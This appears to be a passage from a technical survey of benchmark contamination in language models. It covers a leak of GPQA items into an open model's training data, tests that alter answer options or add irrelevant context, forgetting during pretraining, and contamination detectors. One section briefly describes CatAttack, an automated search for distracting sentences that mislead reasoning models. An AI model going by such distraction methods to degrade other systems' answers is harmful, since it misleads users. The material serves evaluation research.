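A case from July 2026 shows how reworded test items can enter training data unnoticed, even in a careful project. Soofi S is an open model for German and English with about 32 billion parameters, built by a German consortium with funding from the economics ministry. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on about 27 trillion tokens and lists every data source.

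One of those sources, QA-base, was supposed to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. It was included deliberately to give the model practice on the test task, and Droste and colleagues compare it to similar material in the training data of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for the model's second training phase.

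Shortly after the release, people outside the project found paraphrased questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in the published dataset. Some came from GPQA Diamond, the subset on which developers usually report scores, and these appeared in English and in machine-translated German.

The program that assembled QA-base included GPQA's test questions as training material because it selected splits by name. GPQA has no training questions, but its only split has the default name "train". When the team checked the other sources, it found the same mistake with TruthfulQA, the grammar test BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. Soofi S's developers had not reported scores on any of these three benchmarks.

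They had been tracking benchmark scores throughout training and noticed nothing odd. During the phase that included QA-base, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% (64 to 86 of its 198 questions), with no sudden jump when the leaked questions entered the training data. Over the same period, HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science part of MMLU by 9.0.

The leak could account for almost none of the 11.1-point rise in the GPQA Diamond score or for most of it. The model was also improving at science questions in general, and nobody trained a version without the leaked items to separate the two effects. The score on the science part of MMLU rose 9 points. If the GPQA Diamond score would have risen as much without the leak, the leak added about 2 points, but this is only a guess because the two tests differ so much in difficulty.

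Droste and colleagues confirmed the finding and published a revised report. They removed the GPQA Diamond scores in both languages, withdrew a group of held-out tests that had included GPQA, and recalculated the averages for every model they compared. They also released a version of QA-base without the items from the four affected benchmarks and described the incident on the dataset and model pages. This unusually complete disclosure was possible only because the data was public. With a closed model, outsiders would have had to rely on detectors that mostly fail on paraphrases.

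To prevent a repeat, the team now checks each dataset's splits against an approved list based on the original publication, which directly addresses the cause. It will also screen the final training data for n-gram overlap with its benchmarks, but this would probably have missed most of these questions because the English copies were paraphrases and the German ones were translations. In Olmo 3's data, no n-gram filter removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates.

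## Distracting answer options

A model that has memorised a multiple-choice question can recognise the wording of its options. The options also determine how often a guess is right and let a model find the answer by elimination, so changing them can lower a score even if the model has memorised nothing.

### The guessing correction

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a test and guesses the rest. With four options, a quarter of the guesses are right:

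60% + 40% / 4 = 70%

With ten options, only a tenth are:

60% + 40% / 10 = 64%

The score falls by six points although the model knows as much as before. To correct for this, an auditor can convert a score s on questions with n options into the share of answers the model knew:

Known share = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Both scores give 60%, since (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 and (0.64 − 0.10) / 0.90 are both 0.60.

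A leak makes the score fall less when options are added. If the model has memorised the answers to half of the questions it would otherwise guess, it scores 85% with four options and 82% with ten, as long as it still recognises those answers. This is a loss of three points, compared with six for the clean model, so a large fall after adding options is not in itself a sign of memorisation.

The formula assumes that a model either identifies the correct answer or picks at random from all the options. A model that can rule out Earth and Mars in the planet question, but picks at random between Venus and Mercury, has a 50% chance of being right. Adding Saturn and Neptune won't lower that chance if the model can rule them out too.

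Student exam scores fit the formula fairly well. *The effect of the number of distractors* (2021) reports that students answered 90% of questions correctly with one distractor and 81% with seven. A score of 90% with two options implies that they knew 80% of the answers, so the formula predicts a score of 82.5% with eight options.

*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) added five options to each of 12,000 Turkish exam questions, copying them from other questions in the same section. On 981 questions that were also available in their original form, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.7% with five options and 83.1% with ten. The formula predicts 92.9% with ten options, so the lower odds of guessing correctly explain only 0.8 points of the 10.6-point drop.

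Many of the new options were probably also correct answers. If a question asks which planet has no rings and the official answer is Mars, adding Venus creates a second right answer. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions with negative wording like this and by 5.9 points on the others. Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 questions. One judged that 47 had more than one right answer and the other judged that 31 did, though their final judgments were not independent. The ten options were also in a new order, which may have affected the scores too. Bayram does not propose using the scores to rank models.

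This is a reason to be cautious about older results. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a test with images, found that every model's score dropped when the number of options rose from four to ten, and attributed this to fewer lucky guesses. Explanations like this can be checked with a one-line calculation using the guessing formula.

### Recognising an answer without the question

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) removed the questions from six benchmarks and had 17 open models choose from the options alone. Qwen2-72B still got 48.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Shuffling the options made almost no difference. Replacing the three distractors with wrong options from other questions cut the score to 35.3%, so more than half of the model's advantage over guessing depended on the original distractors.

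A model can pick the right option without seeing the question even if the test items haven't leaked into its training data, for example if the right option tends to be the longest. To measure the effect of a leak, Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the test items of 15 MMLU subjects but not on those of 15 others, then tested it on both groups with the questions removed.

| MMLU subjects | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
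|---|---|---|---|
| 15 leaked subjects | 30.8 | 63.1 | 32.3 |
| 15 other subjects | 27.7 | 36.5 | 8.8 |

The second gain comes from practice, which leaves 23.5 points specific to the leak. After training on the test items, the model could often pick out the correct answer from the options alone. The test left out the questions, so these points don't measure how much the leak would raise an ordinary MMLU score.

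Cao and colleagues turned this into a detector called OPD, which shuffles an item's options four times, leaves out the question, and flags the item if the model picks the right answer at least twice. In their trial, OPD caught 85% of the leaked items, but its precision implies that it also flagged 26% of the clean ones. A model that guessed independently each time would be right at least twice in four attempts just as often. The leaked items came from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the clean ones from MMLU, so OPD may partly have been detecting differences between the two benchmarks.

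### Replacing an option with "none of the above"

Several tests change the options when the model is evaluated. The table shows what each does to the planet question.

| Test | Options the model sees |
|---|---|
| Original | A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Earth. D. Mars |
| WiCkeD (here Mars is removed) | A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Earth. D. None of the above |
| "None of the others" | A. Venus. B. None of the other answers. C. Earth. D. Mars |
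| Option order | A. Mars. B. Venus. C. Mercury. D. Earth (one of 24 orders) |
| Borrowed correct answers | A. The femur. B. 1789. C. Mercury. D. Photosynthesis |

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, removed one option at random from each question and added "None of the above" at the end. With four options, the new one is correct a quarter of the time. They left a question unchanged if removing its best answer would make the second-best one correct, as was the case for about 20% of MMLU.

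The scores of 18 open models fell by 12.2 points on average, with losses ranging from 7.3 points for a small DeepSeek reasoning model to 19.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Having models reason step by step barely helped, reducing the average loss from 5.6 points to 5.2 on a group of benchmarks that included MMLU.

A contaminated model that has memorized "Mercury" will still choose it if Mars is the option removed. If Mercury is removed, the model may pick a familiar neighbour, or it may correctly choose "None of the above" because Mercury is missing. The same outcomes are possible for a clean model that has learned the answer. A clean but weak model has to guess, and it loses points if it tends to avoid "None of the above". The size of the score drop under WiCkeD therefore doesn't distinguish these models, and Elhady and colleagues present the method as a way to make benchmarks harder, not as a contamination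 test.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, make a stronger claim for their version, which always replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers". They argue that a model can't get this answer by recall, because it has no connection with the question. They compared MMLU with UNED-Access 2024, a set of unpublished Spanish university entrance questions. The table shows accuracy on the English versions for four of the 16 models.

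| Model | MMLU, original (%) | MMLU, changed (%) | Private test, original (%) | Private test, changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 75 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private test. On the English versions, the average losses were about 36 and 32 percentage points, respectively. Accuracy fell almost as much on the private test, whose questions are very unlikely to have leaked. The slightly larger drop on MMLU could come from contamination, but the two tests also cover different subjects.

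Sánchez Salido and colleagues cite larger losses on questions in their original language than on translations as a second sign of contamination, but their own average losses are larger on the translations. On MMLU, models lost 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private test, they lost 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. An uncontaminated model can also avoid it, since "none of the above" is usually wrong in ordinary quizzes. A contaminated model could also pass the test if it has memorised only the letter "B" and the replacement stays in that position, as in the table.

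The substitution can also produce faulty questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to 100 medical exam questions and had a clinician check the results, and only 68 went into the final test. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. Scores therefore still fall when the questions are carefully checked, but an automated version of the test may exaggerate the drop.

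### People find it harder too

Students also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which this lowered the average exam score from 61.4% to 41.8%. To get such a question right, a student has to reject every other option, and even a student who knows the answer may wonder whether the examiner meant one of the others. Because these students had never seen the test, their fall of about 20 points is strong evidence against attributing a similar fall in a model's score to memorisation.

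Tam and colleagues separated two effects that WiCkeD mixes. They tested 28 models on MMLU questions in which "None of the above" replaced either the right answer or a distractor. Scores hardly changed when it replaced a distractor but fell by 30% to 50% when it replaced the right answer. DeepSeek-V3's score, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The losses were smallest in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate the answer first and then find that it is not among the options.

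They also trained Llama 3 8B on questions of this type, made from MMLU's training split, and tested it before and after.

| MMLU questions | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| "None of the above" is correct | 28.5 | 57.7 |
| "None of the above" is a distractor | 64.1 | 54.7 |

The training doubled the score on the hard version while the ordinary score stayed the same, so much of the original loss came from unfamiliarity with the format. Part of the gain came from a new preference for "None of the above", which the model also chose more often when that was the wrong answer. But the average score on the two altered versions still rose by about ten points.

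These results make the size of the fall in score nearly useless as a measure of contamination. A fairer test would compare a suspect model with a reference model on both old and new questions, and check whether the suspect model's score falls further than the reference model's on the old questions but not on the new ones.

### The order of the options

The order of the options carries no information about the answer, so there is little reason for a model to assign a higher probability to the published order unless it saw that order in training. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) use this to test single items in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*. Four options can appear in 24 orders. The auditor calculates the probability the model assigns to the question and options together in each order, and flags the item if the published order has the highest. If all orders were equally natural,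 the test would wrongly flag 1 item in 24, or 4.2%, for a model that had not seen the items.

A contaminated model should assign the published order a higher probability than the other orders. A clean but weak model may assign a low probability to the whole text, but that probability should be about the same for all 24 orders. Because this test compares probabilities within one model, it can distinguish contamination from weakness, which the "none of the above" test can't.

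To check this, Ni and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 500 MMLU items and compared those items with 500 others. They did the same with Qwen2 7B and CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark of the same type. The last column is calculated from their published accuracy and recall.

| Model and benchmark | Passes through the data | Leaked items caught (%) | Other items flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 1 | 62 | 20 |
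| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 10 | 97 | 15 |
| Qwen2 7B, CMMLU | 1 | 26 | 6 |
| Qwen2 7B, CMMLU | 10 | 100 | 5 |

The false alarm rate is close to the expected 4.2% on CMMLU but four or five times as high on MMLU. Llama 2 may have seen some of the MMLU questions, but many of them also list their options in a natural order, such as numbers from smallest to largest, which any model would prefer. An auditor should therefore check the rate on a model that can't have seen the test before assuming it is 4.2%.

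Ni and colleagues then audited 35 open models. The most striking result was for Qwen2-72B, which preferred the published order on 42% of the items in CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark. Five options can be ordered in 120 ways, so the chance rate is below 1%. It is unlikely that the published order simply reads more naturally, because models outside the Qwen family mostly had rates about a tenth as high on the same items.

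Testing every order of the answer options is impractical for newer benchmarks, where a question with ten options has 3,628,800 possible orders. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) shorten the calculation by showing the model only two options at a time, which leaves 90 ordered pairs. They trained four models for ten passes on 300 items from MMLU or HellaSwag, then tried to distinguish these items from 300 others.

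The scores are F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of leaked items caught. Flagging every item would score 67% here. The full test scored 78% to 96% and the shorter one 83% to 97%, so the shorter test performed about as well. A third method, related to TS-Guessing, has the model write out the options itself. It scored 82% to 100% and doesn't need probabilities, but it gave false alarms on MMLU's moral questions, which all use the same stock options, such as "Wrong, Not wrong".

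None of these methods shows that a leak raised the score. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 51% of the MMLU items that the writing test flagged for it. Hidayat and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict the text of an item may not have learned to choose among its options.

Accuracy can also depend on the order of the options. *ABCD* (2026) found that many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, when the options were in their published order. It attributed this to the models' general preference for certain positions. Memorising the test items could produce the same pattern, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

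### Correct answers borrowed from other questions

The tests so far make an item harder or leave its difficulty unchanged, but the test in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) makes it easier. It replaces every distractor with the correct answer to another question and shuffles the options. If a question about orbits asks for a planet, even a model with almost no knowledge of orbits can rule out a thigh bone and a year, so a clean model should score higher. A contaminated model may match all four options to memorised correct answers and have difficulty choosing between them.

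Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B were trained on test sets in English or in one of seven other languages, then tested in English. The table shows some of the results for Llama.

| Benchmark | Leaked copy | Original options (%) | Borrowed options (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | 63.8 | 90.1 | +26.3 |
| MMLU | English | 98.0 | 81.0 | −17.0 |
| MMLU | French | 79.2 | 36.5 | −42.7 |
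| ARC-Challenge | None | 60.8 | 73.6 | +12.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | English | 91.6 | 31.7 | −59.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | German | 61.2 | 75.0 | +13.8 |
| MathQA | None | 42.0 | 55.6 | +13.6 |
| MathQA | English | 97.8 | 98.1 | +0.3 |

On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the clean and contaminated models' scores mostly moved in opposite directions. The exception was contamination with the German copy of ARC-Challenge, which had raised the original score by less than half a point, so there was little inflation to detect. MathQA was a much weaker test because its options are mostly numbers, which a model can't easily recognise as the answer to some other question. With Qwen, the clean model gained 5.7 points on MathQA and one contaminated model gained 4.6.

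The contaminated models were trained on the leaked items 36 times, and some of their scores with borrowed options were close to chance. That much training may have damaged the models' general ability to answer questions. An in-domain control with the same amount of training would show how much of the drop in scores came from the leak, but Yao and colleagues did not train one.

The main problem with this test is that it can flag a model that is clean but weak. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 23.8% on MMLU with the original options and 25.0% with the borrowed ones. Yao and colleagues take the lack of a clear gain as a sign of possible contamination. But both scores are at the level of guessing, and if memorization had inflated Phi-2's score, it would have done better than that on the original. Phi-2 evidently couldn't handle the questions in the format they used.

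A small gain is also ambiguous for very strong models, because a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points. A large fall from a high original score is much better evidence of contamination, since neither clean model in the experiment fell on any of the three benchmarks.

### Leaked copies with different options

A leaked copy of a question can also have different distractors from the test, for example if a website adds two planets to the options or publishes the question with only the right answer. The copy still links the question to "Mercury", so a model trained on it may recognise the answer on the test. Masked copies of CBT helped GPT-2 Large almost as much as exact copies, but the Hubble models did not always benefit from a leaked answer when the test used a different format.

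*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 on MMLU-Pro questions with different numbers of options and tested them on other questions. Llama always did best when the number of options was the same in training and testing, and Qwen2 nearly always did best when the numbers were the same or close. No test questions leaked into the training data, so the result concerns only format. It suggests that training on a four-option copy of a test prepares a model less well for a ten-option version than training on a ten-option copy would.

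Different distractors should also weaken the cue that Cao and colleagues found. A model trained on a question with Mercury as the correct answer and Saturn and Neptune as distractors doesn't learn to pick Mercury over Venus, Earth and Mars. It can still learn to associate the question with the answer, which is more useful on a normal test. Nobody appears to have trained a recent model on the same test items with different sets of options and compared the scores.

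For text search, the position of the new options matters more than their number. Adding "E. Saturn. F. Neptune." to the end of the planet question leaves all six of the original's 13-grams intact, so a search finds them. Putting Saturn first changes the letter of every later option, and the longest matching run is then the ten words of the question and the letter A, which is too short to contain a 13-gram. This copy retains only 4 of the original's 11 eight-word runs, or 36%, so PaLM's 70% rule would also miss it. Removing the options altogether leaves three of those runs. A search for the question alone would find all these copies.

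Order tests can fail in a similar way. They should still work if options are added at the end, because the first four stay in their published order. But if somebody shuffled the options before the leak, the model will prefer the shuffled order, which the auditor doesn't know. Ni and colleagues have a second version of their test for this case, which flags an item if the most probable of the 24 possible orders is an outlier. At their strictest threshold, it correctly classified 51% of MMLU items after one training pass through the data and 80% after ten, compared with 50% for guessing.

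Guessing can also affect tests for contamination. In the Data Contamination Quiz, a model picks the original wording of a test item from five options, so a model that hasn't seen the items should be right 20% of the time. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) ran the quiz on sets of 100 items, and one set appeared twice under different names. The two results for that set differed by 9.7 points on average and by up to 23 for a single model. A model that scores 30% on the quiz may therefore have seen none of the items.

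## Irrelevant context

*Irrelevant context is* text added to a question that neither changes the correct answer nor helps in finding it, such as the sentence about the library's forty new chairs in front of the planet question. Unlike extra answer options, it doesn't change how often a guess is right, but it can still change a model's answer.

Like irrelevant context, helpful context leaves the correct answer unchanged, but it makes the answer easier to find. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) includes a borderline case between the two. When Llama 3.1 8B was given "In Argentina, people speak the language of" to continue, its top choices were words like "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came first, its top choices were "Spanish" and "Spain". The added sentence contains nothing about Argentina, but it shows what kind of answer is expected.

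Other added text gives a careful reader a reason to answer differently. One of the updated tests that Sun and colleagues examined added a preamble and the words "in the United States" to the question "At what age can you vote?", which made the official answer wrong. A borderline case is a shopping problem that gives a price and then mentions that the goods cost €12 each in last month's sale. The sale is over, so the answer should stay the same, but a reader could wonder why the old price is there.

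### Text around a leaked item

If the chair sentence comes before a leaked copy of the planet question, the model learns to predict the question after that sentence. The test prompt lacks the sentence but still has the question, which is the main cue for the answer, so most of what the model learned should carry over to the test. Text that follows the item in the training data can't be a cue for it.

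Surrounding a benchmark question with unrelated text doesn't prevent a model from memorising it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks one at a time, at random positions, into a large collection of web text. They trained models from scratch on the mixture and compared their accuracy on the leaked questions with their accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

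| Model size | Held-back questions (%) | 4 copies (%) | 12 copies (%) | 144 copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

The same model answered both groups of questions, so any benefit from practice raised both scores. The differences between columns are therefore specific to the leak. Four copies added about 6 points to the small model's score and 16 to the large one's. Less is known about irrelevant text in the same document as the item, apart from the augmented copies of SQuAD and CBT in the GPT-2 Large experiment.

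### Forgetting during later pretraining

The text a model trains on after a leak matters more. Bordt and colleagues measured training length in multiples of 20 tokens per parameter, the amount DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended in 2022. They leaked the questions to the 124-million-parameter model between the first and second multiple, then continued with clean text. After one further multiple, the model still did better on the leaked questions, regardless of how many copies it had seen. They reported no remaining difference after five, even for questions with 144 copies.

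The advantage disappeared completely only when the models trained on new text. When the researchers trained them repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it shrank at first but then levelled off above zero. Models also remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, as in the translation experiments of Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues.

To test a larger model, Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B and trained it on four copies of each question from four benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then ran 13% of the remaining normal training, and 87% of the gain disappeared, leaving about 2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about six times as many tokens to forget as a 1-billion-parameter version, roughly the ratio of their sizes.

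Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. An update made at step t₁ survives to step t₂ with the factor

Remaining share = (1 − γλ) multiplied over all the steps from t₁ + 1 to t₂

where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of an earlier update, so about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. On this basis, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

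These estimates are rough. In the experiments, models forgot faster than the formula implies, and they also forgot without weight decay. The formula also leaves out the indirect influence of early examples on all later updates.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern of forgetting, except that the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five multiples of clean training. According to the paper, the original results show the same remaining effect, which probably comes from differences between the groups of questions. "Completely forgotten" is therefore slightly too strong for the most repeated items.

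Wei and colleagues built their Hubble models partly to study dilution. They put the same leaked material into 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of text, and the models trained on the larger set memorised less of it. Schaeffer and colleagues extended the finding to written solutions by training models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text. More fresh text made clean models better at predicting the official MATH solutions but made heavily contaminated models worse. The effect reversed at 32 copies for a model with 34 million parameters and at only one copy for a model with 93 million.

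All this concerns scores before post-training. As Kocyigit and Yildirim found, finetuning can bring a faded advantage back.

### Detecting an item inside other text

Irrelevant context can also hide a leak from detectors that average over a whole text. Suppose a test item has 40 tokens. A model that trained on it gives them an average log-probability of −0.5, and a model that didn't gives −1.5. Now the auditor scores the item together with 360 tokens of other text, which both models predict at −2.5:

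Seen: (40 × −0.5 + 360 × −2.5) / 400 = −2.3

Unseen: (40 × −1.5 + 360 × −2.5) / 400 = −2.4

The gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1 because the item is only a tenth of the text.

A gap of 0.1 would be enough if everything else were constant, but padding varies in how easy it is to predict. Assume that the averages are normally distributed across texts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for items and 0.3 for padding. The AUROC is then about 92% for items scored alone and 60% for padded ones. Min-K% Prob could do even worse, because nearly all of the tokens it uses would come from the padding.

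An auditor checking a public benchmark can avoid the problem because the item's exact text is known. The auditor can score the item alone, or keep the surrounding text and average over only the item's 40 tokens. If other text preceded the item in the leaked copy, scoring the item alone may weaken the signal slightly, mainly in the opening words, which the model learned to predict after that text.

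This doesn't work if a service returns only one score for the whole prompt. It is also harder when the auditor has many long documents and doesn't know which passages might have leaked. Scoring short overlapping sections would help, but it would require many more comparisons and therefore produce more false alarms. The padding does no harm if the model trained on it too, since the whole document then becomes easier to predict.

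Added text affects a text search the same way added options do. Putting the chair sentence before the planet question leaves the 13-grams intact, but putting it between the question and its options breaks up every one.

### GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp

Researchers have mostly studied irrelevant context by adding it to the test. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from GSM8K's training split that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added one sentence to each, just before the final question. In a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire, for example, the added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago.

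The sentences came from templates that varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it used a name from the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. The researchers checked by hand that the answers stayed the same, and named the resulting set of 58,052 items GSM-IC.

They tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5. With step-by-step prompting, Codex had solved 95 of the 100 original problems. But with the basic prompting methods, the models answered every version with an added sentence correctly for at most 18% of the problems they could originally solve. This measure is severe because one wrong answer rules out a problem. A model that answered each version correctly 96% of the time, independently, would get all 40 versions of a problem right only about 20% of the time.

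The size of the number in the added sentence had little effect on accuracy, but whether the sentence shared words with the problem did affect it. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information improved accuracy, as did giving it a worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence. When the researchers drew 20 solutions per problem, at least one was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the models could still solve them.

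In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. To make GSM-NoOp, they also added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

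| Model | New names and numbers (%) | With added clause (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | −15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | −28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | −31.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 22.3 | −56.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | −62.7 |

Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause generally did not restore its score. Showing it eight different solved problems that contained irrelevant clauses did not restore the score either, at least for Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.

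### Reasoning models and newer results

Both benchmarks came before most of today's reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models by adding one of three sentences to the end of mathematics problems. They found the sentences with CatAttack, an automated search for additions that mislead a weaker model, DeepSeek V3. One sentence is general advice about saving money, and another is the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives. The third is a question about whether the answer might be around 175, which is a misleading hint rather than irrelevant context in the strict sense.

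On 225 problems, DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs from about 2.8% to 8.0%. The higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If the baseline is the error rate of a single attempt and errors are independent, three attempts without any added text would produce

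1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

for R1 and about 8.2% for the smaller model. The combined result could therefore arise even if the sentences had no effect. In practice a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so some of the increase may be real.

The results for single sentences are easier to interpret. Assuming they follow the order in which the paper lists the sentences, R1's error rate was 1.7 times the baseline with the advice, 2.0 times with the hint and 1.0 times, or no increase, with the cat fact. On 225 problems, even a doubling is only three or four additional errors.

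While searching for these sentences, Rajeev and colleagues checked the altered problems that appeared to mislead R1. Only 60% kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent successes were genuine. The evidence that added sentences lengthen answers is somewhat better. With an added sentence, 28% of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as before, though some of that variation would occur between two attempts at an unchanged problem.

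*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the GSM-NoOp test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original items were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Across all 945, scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and no loss was statistically distinguishable from zero.

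A typical clause that was kept mentioned a bulk discount for orders larger than the one in the problem, while a typical rejected clause mentioned last month's sale price. The article concludes that models had reasonably treated the added facts as relevant.

That conclusion goes a little too far. With 117 questions and a score near 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test could have missed a small loss. A bigger problem is the use of a language model, GPT-5.5, to identify ambiguous clauses. It may make the same errors about relevance as the models under test, and the filter would then remove exactly the clauses that cause mistakes. The article treats unusually small apricots as a possible reason to change a count, but most people asked how many kiwis Oliver has would include the small ones. Having people solve all 945 problems would show how many are really ambiguous.

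The result does show that extra text alone no longer lowers these models' accuracy in simple arithmetic. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) supports this for open models. It kept the reasoning needed for each logic problem at four steps and added irrelevant rules. Most models stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and three, including Qwen3.5-9B, still solved every problem with 128. But the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64 rules.

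*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that as irrelevant text became more similar to the question, reasoning models wrote more and got fewer answers right. Making the irrelevant text longer did not lengthen their output, so the models were apparently examining the similar text as if it might be useful. Reasoning models that work with images have a related weakness. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that they mention irrelevant visual cues more often than the models they were built from.

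### Memorisation or misplaced relevance

Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the GSM-NoOp losses to pattern matching. School problems usually contain only the numbers needed to solve them, so a model trained on them may learn to turn every number into an operation. The model then subtracts when a problem mentions smaller fruit and multiplies when it mentions a discount, whether or not the operation is relevant to the question.

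Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the test items leaked, because a model can acquire such a habit from practice on thousands of similar problems. Memorised answers also couldn't have helped much on GSM-NoOp, whose numbers differ from those in GSM8K. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on GSM8K and 94.9% with new names and numbers, so it didn't depend on memorised answers even before the irrelevant clause was added.

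Literal memorisation would protect a model here. If a model had memorised the steps of the kiwi problem and applied them to the new numbers, it would have added the three days and reached 190. It got the answer wrong because it used the added clause. Memorisation would also help on GSM-IC, which keeps the original numbers, so a memorised answer stays correct. Contamination could increase the drop in score only if the added sentence prevented the model from recognising the problem.

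The rival explanation is that models treat every stated fact as relevant because writers seldom include facts for no reason. People do this too. Shi, Chen and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and some adults worse at solving problems. Telling models they could ignore irrelevant information helped them, which fits this explanation well. But solved examples didn't help Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, even though the examples showed that some facts didn't matter, and this is harder to reconcile with the explanation.

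The two explanations overlap, since a model could have learned from school problems that every fact counts. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated artificial school problems with a controlled amount of irrelevant material. This material disturbed both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training can weaken the habit, as models trained on problems with strong distractions did better, including on kinds of problem outside their training. The 14-billion-parameter R1 model also lost accuracy on logic problems from a benchmark published long after its release, so leaked answers can't explain that drop.

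### Contaminated models and their clean twins

A direct test would add the same irrelevant text to the questions given to a contaminated model and its uncontaminated counterpart. Sun and colleagues did this by putting a meaningless web address in front of each question. They chose ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that three detectors had not flagged as contaminated, then trained a copy of each on the test items. In the heavier of two versions of this training, the copies trained only on the test items, for three passes.

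The table shows the share of questions whose result changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, averaged over the ten models. The contaminated models are those with the heavier training.

| Benchmark | Clean model, with and without the address (%) | Clean and contaminated models, original test (%) | Clean and contaminated models, with the address (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 7.6 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
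| MMLU | 5.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.5 | 31.3 | 31.1 |
| GSM8K | 11.5 | 26.3 | 26.2 |
| RepliQA (questions about invented facts) | 0.4 | 40.3 | 40.2 |

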